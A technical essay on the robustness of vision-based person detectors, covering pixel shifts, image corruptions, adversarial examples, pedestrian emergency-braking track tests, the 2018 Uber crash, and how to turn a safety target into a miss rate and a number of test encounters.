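Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to which of two detectors will be more robust. Pathak et al. (2026) found in *Robust Onion* that among open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt names, the more accurate ones were generally also more robust to noise. But *RT-DETR-World* (2026) reports that one detector scored 3.0 points lower than another on COCO and 7.6 points higher on a set of images with natural changes of style and setting.

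### Moving the picture by a pixel

Some changes that flip a network's answer are too small for a person to notice. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shifted images by one pixel and checked whether each network's top answer changed. For ordinary crops of photographs, it changed in about 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, it changed in almost 30% of cases for some networks.

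Shifting a picture slightly can change a network's answer, even though a convolutional layer treats every position alike, so that moving the picture should only move the map of results. The cause is subsampling, in which the network keeps only some positions of each map, often every second one, to reduce computation. Suppose a window responds only when a shoulder lies exactly at its centre. If the network keeps only the even positions, it loses that response whenever the shoulder is on an odd pixel. After many such steps, one of the tested networks keeps only one position in 60 in each direction, so its architecture guarantees an unchanged answer for only one shift in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted copies helps mainly with images that resemble the training images.

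Newer designs still show this effect, but there is now a good remedy. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) examines a transformer, a newer type of network that compares patches of an image with one another. Random shifts by whole pixels changed its answer on 8.6% of images. A redesigned version that avoids the subsampling error changed its answer on 0.5%, with almost the same accuracy (81.8% against 82.0%). The original network classified 82.0% of unshifted images correctly, but only 70.9% correctly at every shift tested. About one image in nine therefore passed when unshifted but failed at one or more of the shifts. These shifts moved pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge, which doesn't happen in a real camera.

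These experiments used classifiers. Detectors have a related problem that *Albireo* (2026) calls flicker. A detector finds an object in one frame and loses it in the next, though the object is still visible. Slight changes in lighting, blur, size or occlusion are enough to cause this. To compensate, *Albireo* retains a recently confirmed object for up to two missed frames.

Flicker is probably the least worrying weakness in this section for a machine that has time to stop. A person walking towards a truck shifts in the image from frame to frame, so a miss that depends on exact position tends not to last, whereas a miss caused by the background or the light can last for the whole encounter.

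### Dust, smoke and dim light

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) systematically tested how networks handle damaged images. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and low contrast, to standard test photographs at five strengths each, and compared networks developed over several years. The error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet, an early network, to 23.9% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on damaged images, but only because its error rate on clean images was lower, since damage raised its error rate by about as much as it raised AlexNet's.

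Larger networks trained on far more images have done better. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 9.1% on images with severe loss of contrast, while a larger network, pre-trained on some 300 million images, scored 46.2%. But the larger network scored 86.2% on clean images, so the loss of contrast still reduced its accuracy by almost half.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured the same effect on person detection. Their study is a preprint from a high school, but the design is careful and they have released their code and results. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, as an operator in the field would have to. The table gives the share of people found in aerial photographs of wilderness as they reduced the light.

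| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.5% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| 33% | 45.1% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 13% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RT-DETR was the best of the three detectors in full light but found nobody when the light was cut to a third. People were still detectable at that level, since Faster R-CNN found almost half of them in the same images. Changing RT-DETR's threshold would not have fixed this, because its average precision, which takes every threshold into account, fell from 83.5 to 0.1. The people in these pictures are small and the darkness is simulated, so the percentages don't apply to a camera on a truck. But a tester who used daylight results to choose among the three detectors would have picked the wrong one for dusk.

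Smoke and dust are an even clearer example of a result that doesn't carry over. At the highest strength, they reduced the overall contrast of the images almost equally. But on images taken from lower altitude, YOLOv11 found 39% of the people in simulated smoke and only 6% in simulated dust. Vinaykumar and Kamasani didn't establish whether the dust's colour, texture or grain was responsible. A tester who measured contrast and relied on the smoke result would have greatly overestimated how many people the detector would find in dust.

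Results from one camera can also fail to hold for another. In heavy simulated rain, YOLOv11 found 86% of the people in the lower-altitude images and 6% of those in the high-altitude images. The simulation scaled the rain streaks to the size of the frame, so they were several times longer in the larger high-altitude images, although the people were about the same size in pixels in both sets. A pass in heavy rain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image and of the people in it.

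Training on dim images helped only partly. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors further on moderately darkened pictures and tested them in the darkest condition, which they had left out of training. YOLOv11 improved from 0% to 19%. RT-DETR improved to 6%, but lost more than three percentage points in 17 of 24 other bad conditions, while Faster R-CNN improved slightly in those conditions on average. On real night photographs of city streets, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people, up from 2 before retraining. Some of that failure comes from the change of scene, because the detector had never been trained on city streets.

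Findings on foundation models, large pre-trained networks that developers adapt to their own tasks, are mixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta under nine everyday image changes and judged them generally non-robust, though transformers did better than older designs. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), a review with its own tests, credits three open-vocabulary detectors with "remarkable robustness". *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that average precision for this class of detector approaches zero under severe noise and pixelation. Both findings can be true because the review averages results over many kinds of image damage. A detector with a good average can still detect almost nothing in one condition, which leaves a person in the danger zone unprotected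 when that condition occurs.

The operator may also get no warning from the output. When the detectors in *AegisBench* lost people, the box usually disappeared rather than moving to the wrong place, so the output looked the same as it would for an empty scene.

### Errors that random tests don't find

The changes described so far occur naturally, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for changes deliberately. They used an optimisation procedure to find the smallest alteration that would make a network misclassify a given image, and for every image they tried, they found one too slight to see. These altered images are now called adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the errors aren't just due to one network's weights.

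Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference between their own tests and this kind of search in two formulas. Let $f(x)$ be the network's answer for image $x$, and $y$ the right answer. Their tests measure the average over a set $C$ of ordinary kinds of damage $c$, whereas an adversarial search looks for the worst change $\delta$ within a small limit $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert < b} \Pr(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

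A threshold sensor's average and worst-case performance are closely related, and an engineer can find the worst case by testing the sensor under the most adverse combination of conditions. With a network, an engineer can infer almost nothing about the worst case from a good average. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced the accuracy to 0%. The researchers describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling near an image rarely hits.

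Current models still have this weakness. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested models with specially designed patterns placed in the scene. To exclude failures caused merely by covering part of the object, it counted only cases in which a plain grey patch caused no failure. Conventional and open-vocabulary detectors failed in 18% to 78% of these cases, and vision-language models in 9% to 58%. The best vision-language model did better than the best detector, but two others did worse than some detectors, so a buyer can't rely on the type of model to judge how well it will resist such patterns.

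These percentages don't estimate how often a detector would miss an ordinary worker, because few people in a factory want to hide from a safety system. Ordinary clothing can also cause failures without being designed to, as braking tests with reflective strips show, but those failures are measured separately. Adversarial examples show that a detector can pass on an image and on a thousand randomly altered copies of it, and still fail on another copy that looks the same, so a tester can't infer from those passes that it will pass on every similar image.

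### How much does smoothness help?

Engineers who work with neural networks could object that networks are mostly smooth, meaning that a small change to the input usually causes a small change in the score. Otherwise networks could never recognise a new photograph. There is good evidence for this smoothness. Even the weak transformer above kept its answer for more than 90% of shifted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows that the average performance of four recent detectors falls steadily as most kinds of damage get stronger, without sudden gaps like the one in the toy detector.

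Smoothness can even turn a single pass into a guarantee. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then a test with score $s$ and threshold $t$ covers every input within a distance of

$$r = \frac{s - t}{L}$$

The toy detector's slope is never steeper than 6. The pass at 0.4, with a score of 1.2, therefore guarantees a pass for every input within $(1.2 - 0.3)/6 = 0.15$, from 0.25 to 0.55. The pass at 0.8 guarantees the same from 0.65 to 0.95. Neither test covers the inputs between 0.55 and 0.65, where the misses are. A tester who had recorded the scores and known the maximum slope would have tried 0.6 next.

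This works badly for images, because distance between images doesn't correspond to what people care about. Take the one-megapixel image again, with every value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and measure distance in the usual way, as the square root of the sum of squared differences. Brightening the whole image by 0.05, which is barely noticeable, moves it by

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 87$$

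Now remove a person who is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and suppose that each of the 15,000 values involved changes by 0.3. The image moves by only

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{15{,}000} \approx 37$$

A slope limit strict enough to guarantee that slight brightening never changed the detector's answer would also guarantee the same answer with and without the person. A useful detector has to respond strongly to some small changes and ignore much larger ones. Formal verification can sometimes prove that one specified change, such as brightening, won't alter the answer for one image, but each new person or scene needs a new proof.

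Developers can still make networks smoother. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) describes a system that removes haze from an image and then looks for objects. Slight differences in the haze made its detections unstable, and training that limited how fast the outputs could change made them steadier. A smoother detector is easier to test because its misses probably cover wider ranges of similar inputs, which a test sample is more likely to hit. But even when the average detection rate changes steadily, results for individual people may not. If a detector finds 90% of people in light fog and 80% in thicker fog, it may still miss some people in light fog whom it would find in thicker fog.

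Testers can estimate the share of people a detector misses at a site, without assuming that its response is smooth, by testing it on a random sample of the encounters that occur there. Suppose the brightness at a site is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. A thousand random tests of the toy detector would show about 125 misses, so the site manager would know that it misses about one person in eight. This estimate holds only as long as the site stays the same. The detector will miss everyone if new lamps keep the hall at a steady brightness of 0.6.

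## What track tests and crashes show about missed pedestrians

Most of the public evidence on how person detectors perform in use comes from cars. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes if the car's sensors detect a pedestrian in its path and the driver doesn't react in time. These systems are finished products, so anyone with a test track can drive a car equipped with AEB at a dummy and see whether it stops.

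### Fewer crashes, except on dark roads

*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, states that AEB with pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27%. The figure comes from Cicchino's 2022 analysis of police-reported crashes. RevZilla's *reflective gear may confuse emergency braking driver aids* gives her results by lighting. With AEB, the odds of a pedestrian crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower in the dark or at twilight with artificial light. At night without artificial light, cars with and without AEB did equally well.

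These figures are based on real pedestrians in whatever they were wearing, which no track test can match. But they are averages, and the one condition in which the benefit disappears is important because most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Preventing about a quarter of crashes is also a good result only for a system that backs up a human driver. It would be grossly inadequate for a driverless warehouse truck whose detector is the only thing protecting people on foot.

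### Three cars and four outfits

IIHS then studied whether street lighting or more conspicuous clothing would help at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars with an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road. Each car approached the dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) and would hit it unless the car braked by itself.

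The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, black with a retroreflective running jacket, black with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints, or all white. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it shines brightly in headlights. The crossing was either unlit or lit to 10 or 20 lux. The US highway authority recommends 20 lux. The table shows the average percentage of its speed that each car lost before reaching the dummy with its headlights on low beam. A figure of 100% means the car always stopped in time.

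| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
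| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with strips. Strips at the joints help human drivers by making the pattern of movement recognisable as walking. The Subaru stopped for the same dummy in all but one run, so the task was possible with equipment on sale in 2023.

With the dummy in white, the Honda's speed reduction rose from 0% to 95% and then fell to 62% as the light increased. The Mazda's barely changed, at 38%, 33% and 32%, although the same increase in light raised it from 30% to 84% when the dummy wore black. The Mazda slowed more for white clothing or the jacket than for black on the unlit road, but slowed most for black at 20 lux. Leaving aside the strips, the hardest outfit to detect therefore depends on the light, so a tester can't choose the worst case in advance.

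On the unlit road, high beams helped both cars with the dummy in black, raising the Honda's reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in an IIHS night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Yet under street lighting it slowed for a dummy in plain black clothing and never for one in black clothing with reflective strips, so dark clothing is not the cautious choice for testing this car that a thin, dark cylinder is for testing a laser scanner. Kidd and Spivey suggest that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly, and recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing.

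### Test plans that would have missed this

If a tester had kept the dummy in black and changed only the lighting, both cars would have improved with every increase in light. The tester would have concluded that light helps, which is true for black clothing, but would not have found that two of the cars did not respond to a person wearing strips.

A tester who changed only the clothing, on an unlit road, would have found the Mazda's problem with the strips. But the tester would probably have concluded that clothing doesn't affect the Honda, which would have scored 0% all four times. At 10 lux, the Honda's scores for black and white clothing differ by 86 percentage points.

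Doing both series, one factor at a time, still doesn't predict the combinations. For the Mazda, going from no light to 20 lux adds 54 points with the dummy in black, and changing from black to white adds 8 points on the unlit road. If the two effects simply added up, the reduction for a white outfit at 20 lux would be

$$30 + 54 + 8 = 92\%$$

The measured speed reduction was 32%. From 25 mph, that means reaching the dummy at an average of 17 mph instead of the predicted 2 mph. The same sum for the jacket predicts a 107% reduction, which would be more than enough to stop the car, but the Mazda slowed by only 62%.

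The Subaru's only collision happened at 10 lux, when the pedestrian dummy wore strips. A tester who tried every outfit, but only on the unlit road and at full lighting, would have recorded no collisions.

### How much rests on a few runs

Kidd and Spivey ran 167 trials. They tested each car in 26 combinations of clothing, lighting, headlights and crossing direction, running each combination at most three times and stopping early if the first results agreed. This averages slightly more than two runs per combination for each car. Each figure in the table combines crossings from the left and right, so it represents about four runs, and a single run in which the car failed to react can lower it by 25 points.

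The Honda's drop from 95% to 62% could therefore come from one or two bad runs. Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests, and they reported no evidence that more street lighting made any system worse. That seems a fair reading of the white-clothing results, even though the IIHS release mentions the drop. The Mazda's slight decline with white clothing is even weaker evidence that lighting hurt performance.

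The result for the strips is much firmer. Each of the two cars made about a dozen runs with the strips, across three lighting levels and two crossing directions, and never slowed. If a car reacted in half of such runs, the probability of 12 failures in a row would be 1 in 4,096.

It is unknown why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright segments instead of a whole human figure. All three cars used cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the cars that failed had both. The researchers also point out that road workers wear strips on fluorescent material, not on black, which might leave the human outline intact.

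### Four newer cars and real workwear

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American Automobile Association (AAA), comes close to testing that idea. AAA tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years with a dummy, first in standard clothing and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material. The high-visibility clothing met the highest class of the US standard. The cars drove at 40 km/h towards the dummy as it crossed at walking pace, by day and at night on an unlit road with low beams. AAA had run the same night-time test in 2019 on earlier versions of the same four models. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

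| Car | 2019 test, night, standard | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

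In 2019, none of the cars even gave a warning at night. The newer ones avoided the dummy in 60% of night-time runs when it wore standard clothing, which is too large an improvement to be luck. So Cicchino's finding of no benefit on unlit roads may no longer hold for the best new cars. But the Camry and the Tesla account for nine of the 12 successes.

The Camry avoided the dummy every time. It started braking about 13 metres away regardless of the light or the dummy's clothing, and never came closer than 1.3 metres.

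The Accord was equally reliable by day. At night it reacted to standard clothing in three runs out of five, stopping in time in two and hitting the dummy at 17.5 km/h in the third. When the dummy wore high-visibility clothing at night, the car hit it in all five runs without warning or braking. A tester who tried high-visibility clothing only by day, and only standard clothing at night, would have had no sign that the car would fail every run when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing in the dark. The total for all four cars also hides this failure, because it rises from 12 to 13.

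Five runs call for some caution in blaming the clothing. If clothing made no difference, the three night-time runs in which the Accord braked would still all fall in the standard-clothing group about one time in 12. Another Honda model failed to react to reflective strips, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two cars may not share the same system. The Malibu's improvement from one success to three is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about one time in four.

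AAA didn't establish why the Accord stopped reacting. It tested one car of each model, with one size of dummy on one dry track, so the results don't show how often these cars would miss real road workers.

### When the dummy is detected but still hit

These tests measure whether a car stops, which depends on the brakes and the software controlling them as well as on the detector. In the night-time runs with standard clothing, the Malibu reacted to the dummy four times out of five but avoided it only once. It warned at 9 to 15 metres, compared with 17 to 20 metres by day. A car braking at 1 g needs just over 6 metres to stop from 40 km/h, plus the distance it covers while the brakes build up force. In two of the runs the Malibu began braking at 7 metres, which was too late.

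Late detection doesn't explain every collision. In one run the Malibu began braking 8.88 metres from the dummy and stopped with more than a metre to spare. In another it began braking at 8.81 metres, but it braked much less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. The detector may have lost the dummy after first finding it, or the braking software may have behaved differently. AAA's measurements can't show which, because AAA took them from outside the system. A manufacturer could find out by recording the detector's output for every image during the run.

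By day, the Tesla warned the driver in all five runs with standard clothing, so it had detected the dummy, but it never braked automatically. At night, with the same clothing, it braked automatically every time. In the daytime runs, the test driver lifted off the accelerator at each warning, as the procedure required, and regenerative braking slowed the car gently. The dummy cleared the car by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs, and the car hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. AAA comments that regenerative braking was sufficient to avoid an impact, which doesn't account for the two collisions.

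### One pedestrian, several labels

In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, including cameras, radar and a laser scanner. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system recorded.

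| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
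| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed the woman's label, it discarded her previous positions, so it could no longer calculate which way she was moving. It treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's system had located the pedestrian early enough to stop. The car was still about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping from about 45 mph takes roughly 42 metres, even within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how abruptly the system could brake. But the software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

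The safety board said the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The changing labels therefore don't explain the death by themselves, and they came from an experimental system that is now eight years old. But they show a kind of miss that a simple test could overlook. A tester who checked only whether the system had detected some object where the woman was would have recorded a success more than five seconds before impact.

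Experience on the route hadn't revealed the problem either. Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times before the crash.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and calculated that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the simulation is evidence that braking could have prevented the collision or reduced its speed, but doesn't establish that the detector would have recognised a woman with a bicycle in the dark. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

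### Investigations in 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and needs an attentive driver. In March 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA escalated an investigation into how it performs in poor visibility. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters story, NHTSA had reports of nine possibly related incidents, one of them fatal. The regulator is concerned that the system failed to recognise when glare or dust was impairing its cameras, or warned drivers only immediately before a crash. Tesla's analysis indicated that an update to the visibility warning might have affected three of the nine.

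The person killed was a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona highway in November 2023. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a report on her family's settlement of its lawsuit, says she had got out to help direct traffic in sun glare after an earlier accident. NHTSA has said that in many of the crashes the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. That statement is about vehicles, so it doesn't establish whether the system detected the woman.

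Outsiders can't easily find out more. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case, nearly all fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA also believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, according to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from nine incidents when others may have gone unreported and the number of pedestrians the cars encountered is unknown.

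A collision doesn't always mean the detector missed someone. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, who had got out of a queuing car and run across the road. According to the safety board's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and the child reported minor injuries. Waymo claims, in a statement reposted in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and slowed the car to under 6 mph. If that is right, the detector worked but the car had too little distance left to stop. Crash records also leave out cases where a detector misses someone who happens to step clear in time.

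## Turning a safety target into a miss rate and a number of trials

Track tests and crash reports show that detectors miss people, but they do not establish how many misses are too many. That limit depends on how much harm the people responsible for a machine are willing to tolerate. From that level of harm, an engineer can calculate the share of encounters in which the detector may miss a person, and then the number of trials needed to support the claim that it stays within that share.

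### From tolerable harm to missed encounters

Suppose the company running the warehouse trucks tolerates one serious injury per 10 million truck hours caused by a working detector missing a person. Injuries caused by broken parts have a separate limit. With 100 trucks each running 6,000 hours a year, that is one injury about every 17 years.

Call this limit $h$. Let $r$ be the number of encounters an hour, and $q$ the share of missed encounters that end in injury, since people often notice the truck and step aside. With one encounter an hour and one injury for every ten misses, the permitted miss probability per encounter is

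$$p_{\text{enc}} = \frac{h}{r\,q} = \frac{10^{-7}}{1 \times 0.1} = 10^{-6}$$

The detector may miss one encounter in a million.

$q$ is usually a guess, and people who have learned to trust the trucks may stop stepping aside. A cautious assessor would set it to 1, which makes the requirement ten times stricter. The company has more control over $r$. If a fence keeps people out of an aisle except about once in 1,000 truck hours, the permitted miss rate there rises to 1 in 1,000. A fence is probably much cheaper than a detector that is a thousand times better.

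### From an encounter to a single image

Suppose the camera takes five images between the moment a person comes into view and the last moment when braking still helps, and the truck stops if the detector finds the person in any of them. If misses in different images were independent, the limit on the miss rate per image would be

$$p_{\text{image}} = \left(10^{-6}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.063$$

So a detector could miss a person in 6% of images and still miss only one encounter in a million.

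Stopping for a single detection also causes many false trips, so designers often require several. Pai derives a limit for the aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows the sign detector to fail in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system needs detections in at least six of 12 images, so it fails if seven or more are misses:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

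The formula gives 2 failures in 10,000 when the miss rate per image, $p$, is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate, the formula gives about 5 failures in 100,000.

### Misses come in runs

Both calculations treat each image as a fresh chance to find the person. But consecutive images show the same person in the same coat and the same light. With a miss rate of 1% per image, the probability of five misses in a row is

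$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

if the misses are independent. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is

$$0.01 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66%. That is one encounter in about 150 instead of one in 10 billion, at the same miss rate per image.

Under this second assumption, the truck would need 89 images instead of five to bring the figure down to one in a million. At ten images a second, it would need almost nine seconds to capture them while braking could still help. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that every run of misses eventually ends. In the track tests, two cars never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips. If one person in 1,000 is invisible to a detector in every image, the detector will miss at least one encounter in 1,000, however many images it takes.

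The aircraft system's limit of a 0.1 miss probability per image is also too loose if misses come in runs. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability that the first seven images are all misses is $0.1 \times 0.9^6$, or about 5.3%, which is more than 250 times the permitted failure rate. Pai accepts that video images aren't independent. He uses the formula only to set requirements, and says that engineers must verify the finished component with realistic, dependent data. That is reasonable, but a detector could meet the limit per image and still fail the requirement Pai derived it from, so the tester has to check whole encounters.

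### What average precision leaves out

Average precision doesn't show whether a detector meets such a requirement, because it combines misses with false reports over all thresholds and doesn't reflect how misses are distributed among encounters.

Suppose two detectors are each tested on 100 encounters of 30 images, and each misses 30 of the 3,000 images. The first misses one image in each of 30 encounters, and the truck stops every time. The second misses all 30 images of one encounter, and the truck hits the person. The two detectors could have the same average precision.

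Overall accuracy is an even worse measure, because if people appear in 1% of the images, a detector that never reports anyone is right 99% of the time.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a laser-based detector for cars. They chose a threshold in clear weather that kept the share of wrong detections below a limit, then used it in rain. The average share of wrong detections among those the system accepted rose from 9% to 17%. Yet the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a score separates correct detections from wrong ones, rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so anyone checking only that measure would have missed the increase in errors.

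A limit on wrong detections can also make misses more common. When Patel and Jung applied a 1% limit after a change of conditions, the thresholds that met it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the system discarded most of the cars it had found. Patel and Jung recommend a separate target for missed objects.

### Counting clean encounters

A person detector has no noise model like the one that let an engineer extrapolate from 100 readings of a threshold sensor, so the tester has to run trials and count the misses.

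If the true miss probability is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent encounters without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The usual choice is to make $n$ large enough that a detector with this miss rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small.

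| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed, without a miss | Time at one encounter an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 342 years |

Testers can stage encounters instead of waiting for them. At five minutes each, 2,995 encounters would take about 250 hours, or six working weeks. Three million would take about 125 working years.

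The 95% confidence that testers attach to such a result means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system meets the limit.

Good detectors can also fail the test. A detector that misses one encounter in 2,000, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. One that is ten times better than the limit has a 74% chance. Developers can improve their odds with a longer test, which for the same limit can allow one miss in about 4,740 encounters or two in about 6,300. The tester has to fix these numbers in advance, because someone who keeps adding encounters until the result looks acceptable will pass bad detectors more than 5% of the time.

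### How many trials are there in 100,000 images?

Suppose a test set contains 100,000 images from encounters of 30 images each, and the results for any two images from the same encounter have a correlation of 0.9. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information about the miss rate per image:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{100{,}000}{1 + (30-1)\times 0.9} = \frac{100{,}000}{27.1} \approx 3{,}700$$

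The set contains only 3,333 encounters, and after the first image of each, the other 29 add very little. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring images but fades with distance, as in the example of five misses in a row, the set is equivalent to about 7,500 independent trials.

For the miss rate per encounter, the tester has 3,333 trials, however correlated the images are. Zero misses in those trials would support a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000. A tester who mistakenly counted each image as a trial would claim about 1 in 33,000.

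Patel and Jung made 240 comparisons on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving data, to find out whether a detector still met a limit after conditions changed. When they counted every frame as a trial, 168 comparisons gave a definite answer, but only five did when they counted every recording as a trial. Supporting a limit of 1% takes at least 299 clean recordings, and the validation sets of nuScenes and KITTI have only 150 and 45. Even the recordings may not be independent, because some nuScenes scenes come from one continuous drive and share the vehicle, the day and the weather. Similarly, if ten volunteers walk past a truck 300 times each, the 3,000 encounters cover only ten people's ways of walking.

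### What the count takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. If every volunteer walks upright, 2,995 encounters without a miss provide no evidence about the fitters who kneel behind pallets. At the site where fitters often kneel, the true miss rate would still be 2%, about 20 times the supposed limit.

The detector, including the software and chip that run it, also has to stay the same throughout the trials, so results from before an update don't automatically count towards the new version's total.

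Finally, someone has to notice the misses. If reviewers find only half of them, 2,995 encounters without a recorded miss support a limit of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. The problem is worse if the detector itself triggers the recording, because the log will then contain no complete misses. A test needs another way to establish that a person was there, such as a second sensor, a staged schedule or someone watching the video.

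### When testing would take centuries

Safety researchers met this problem long before anyone used neural networks to detect people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

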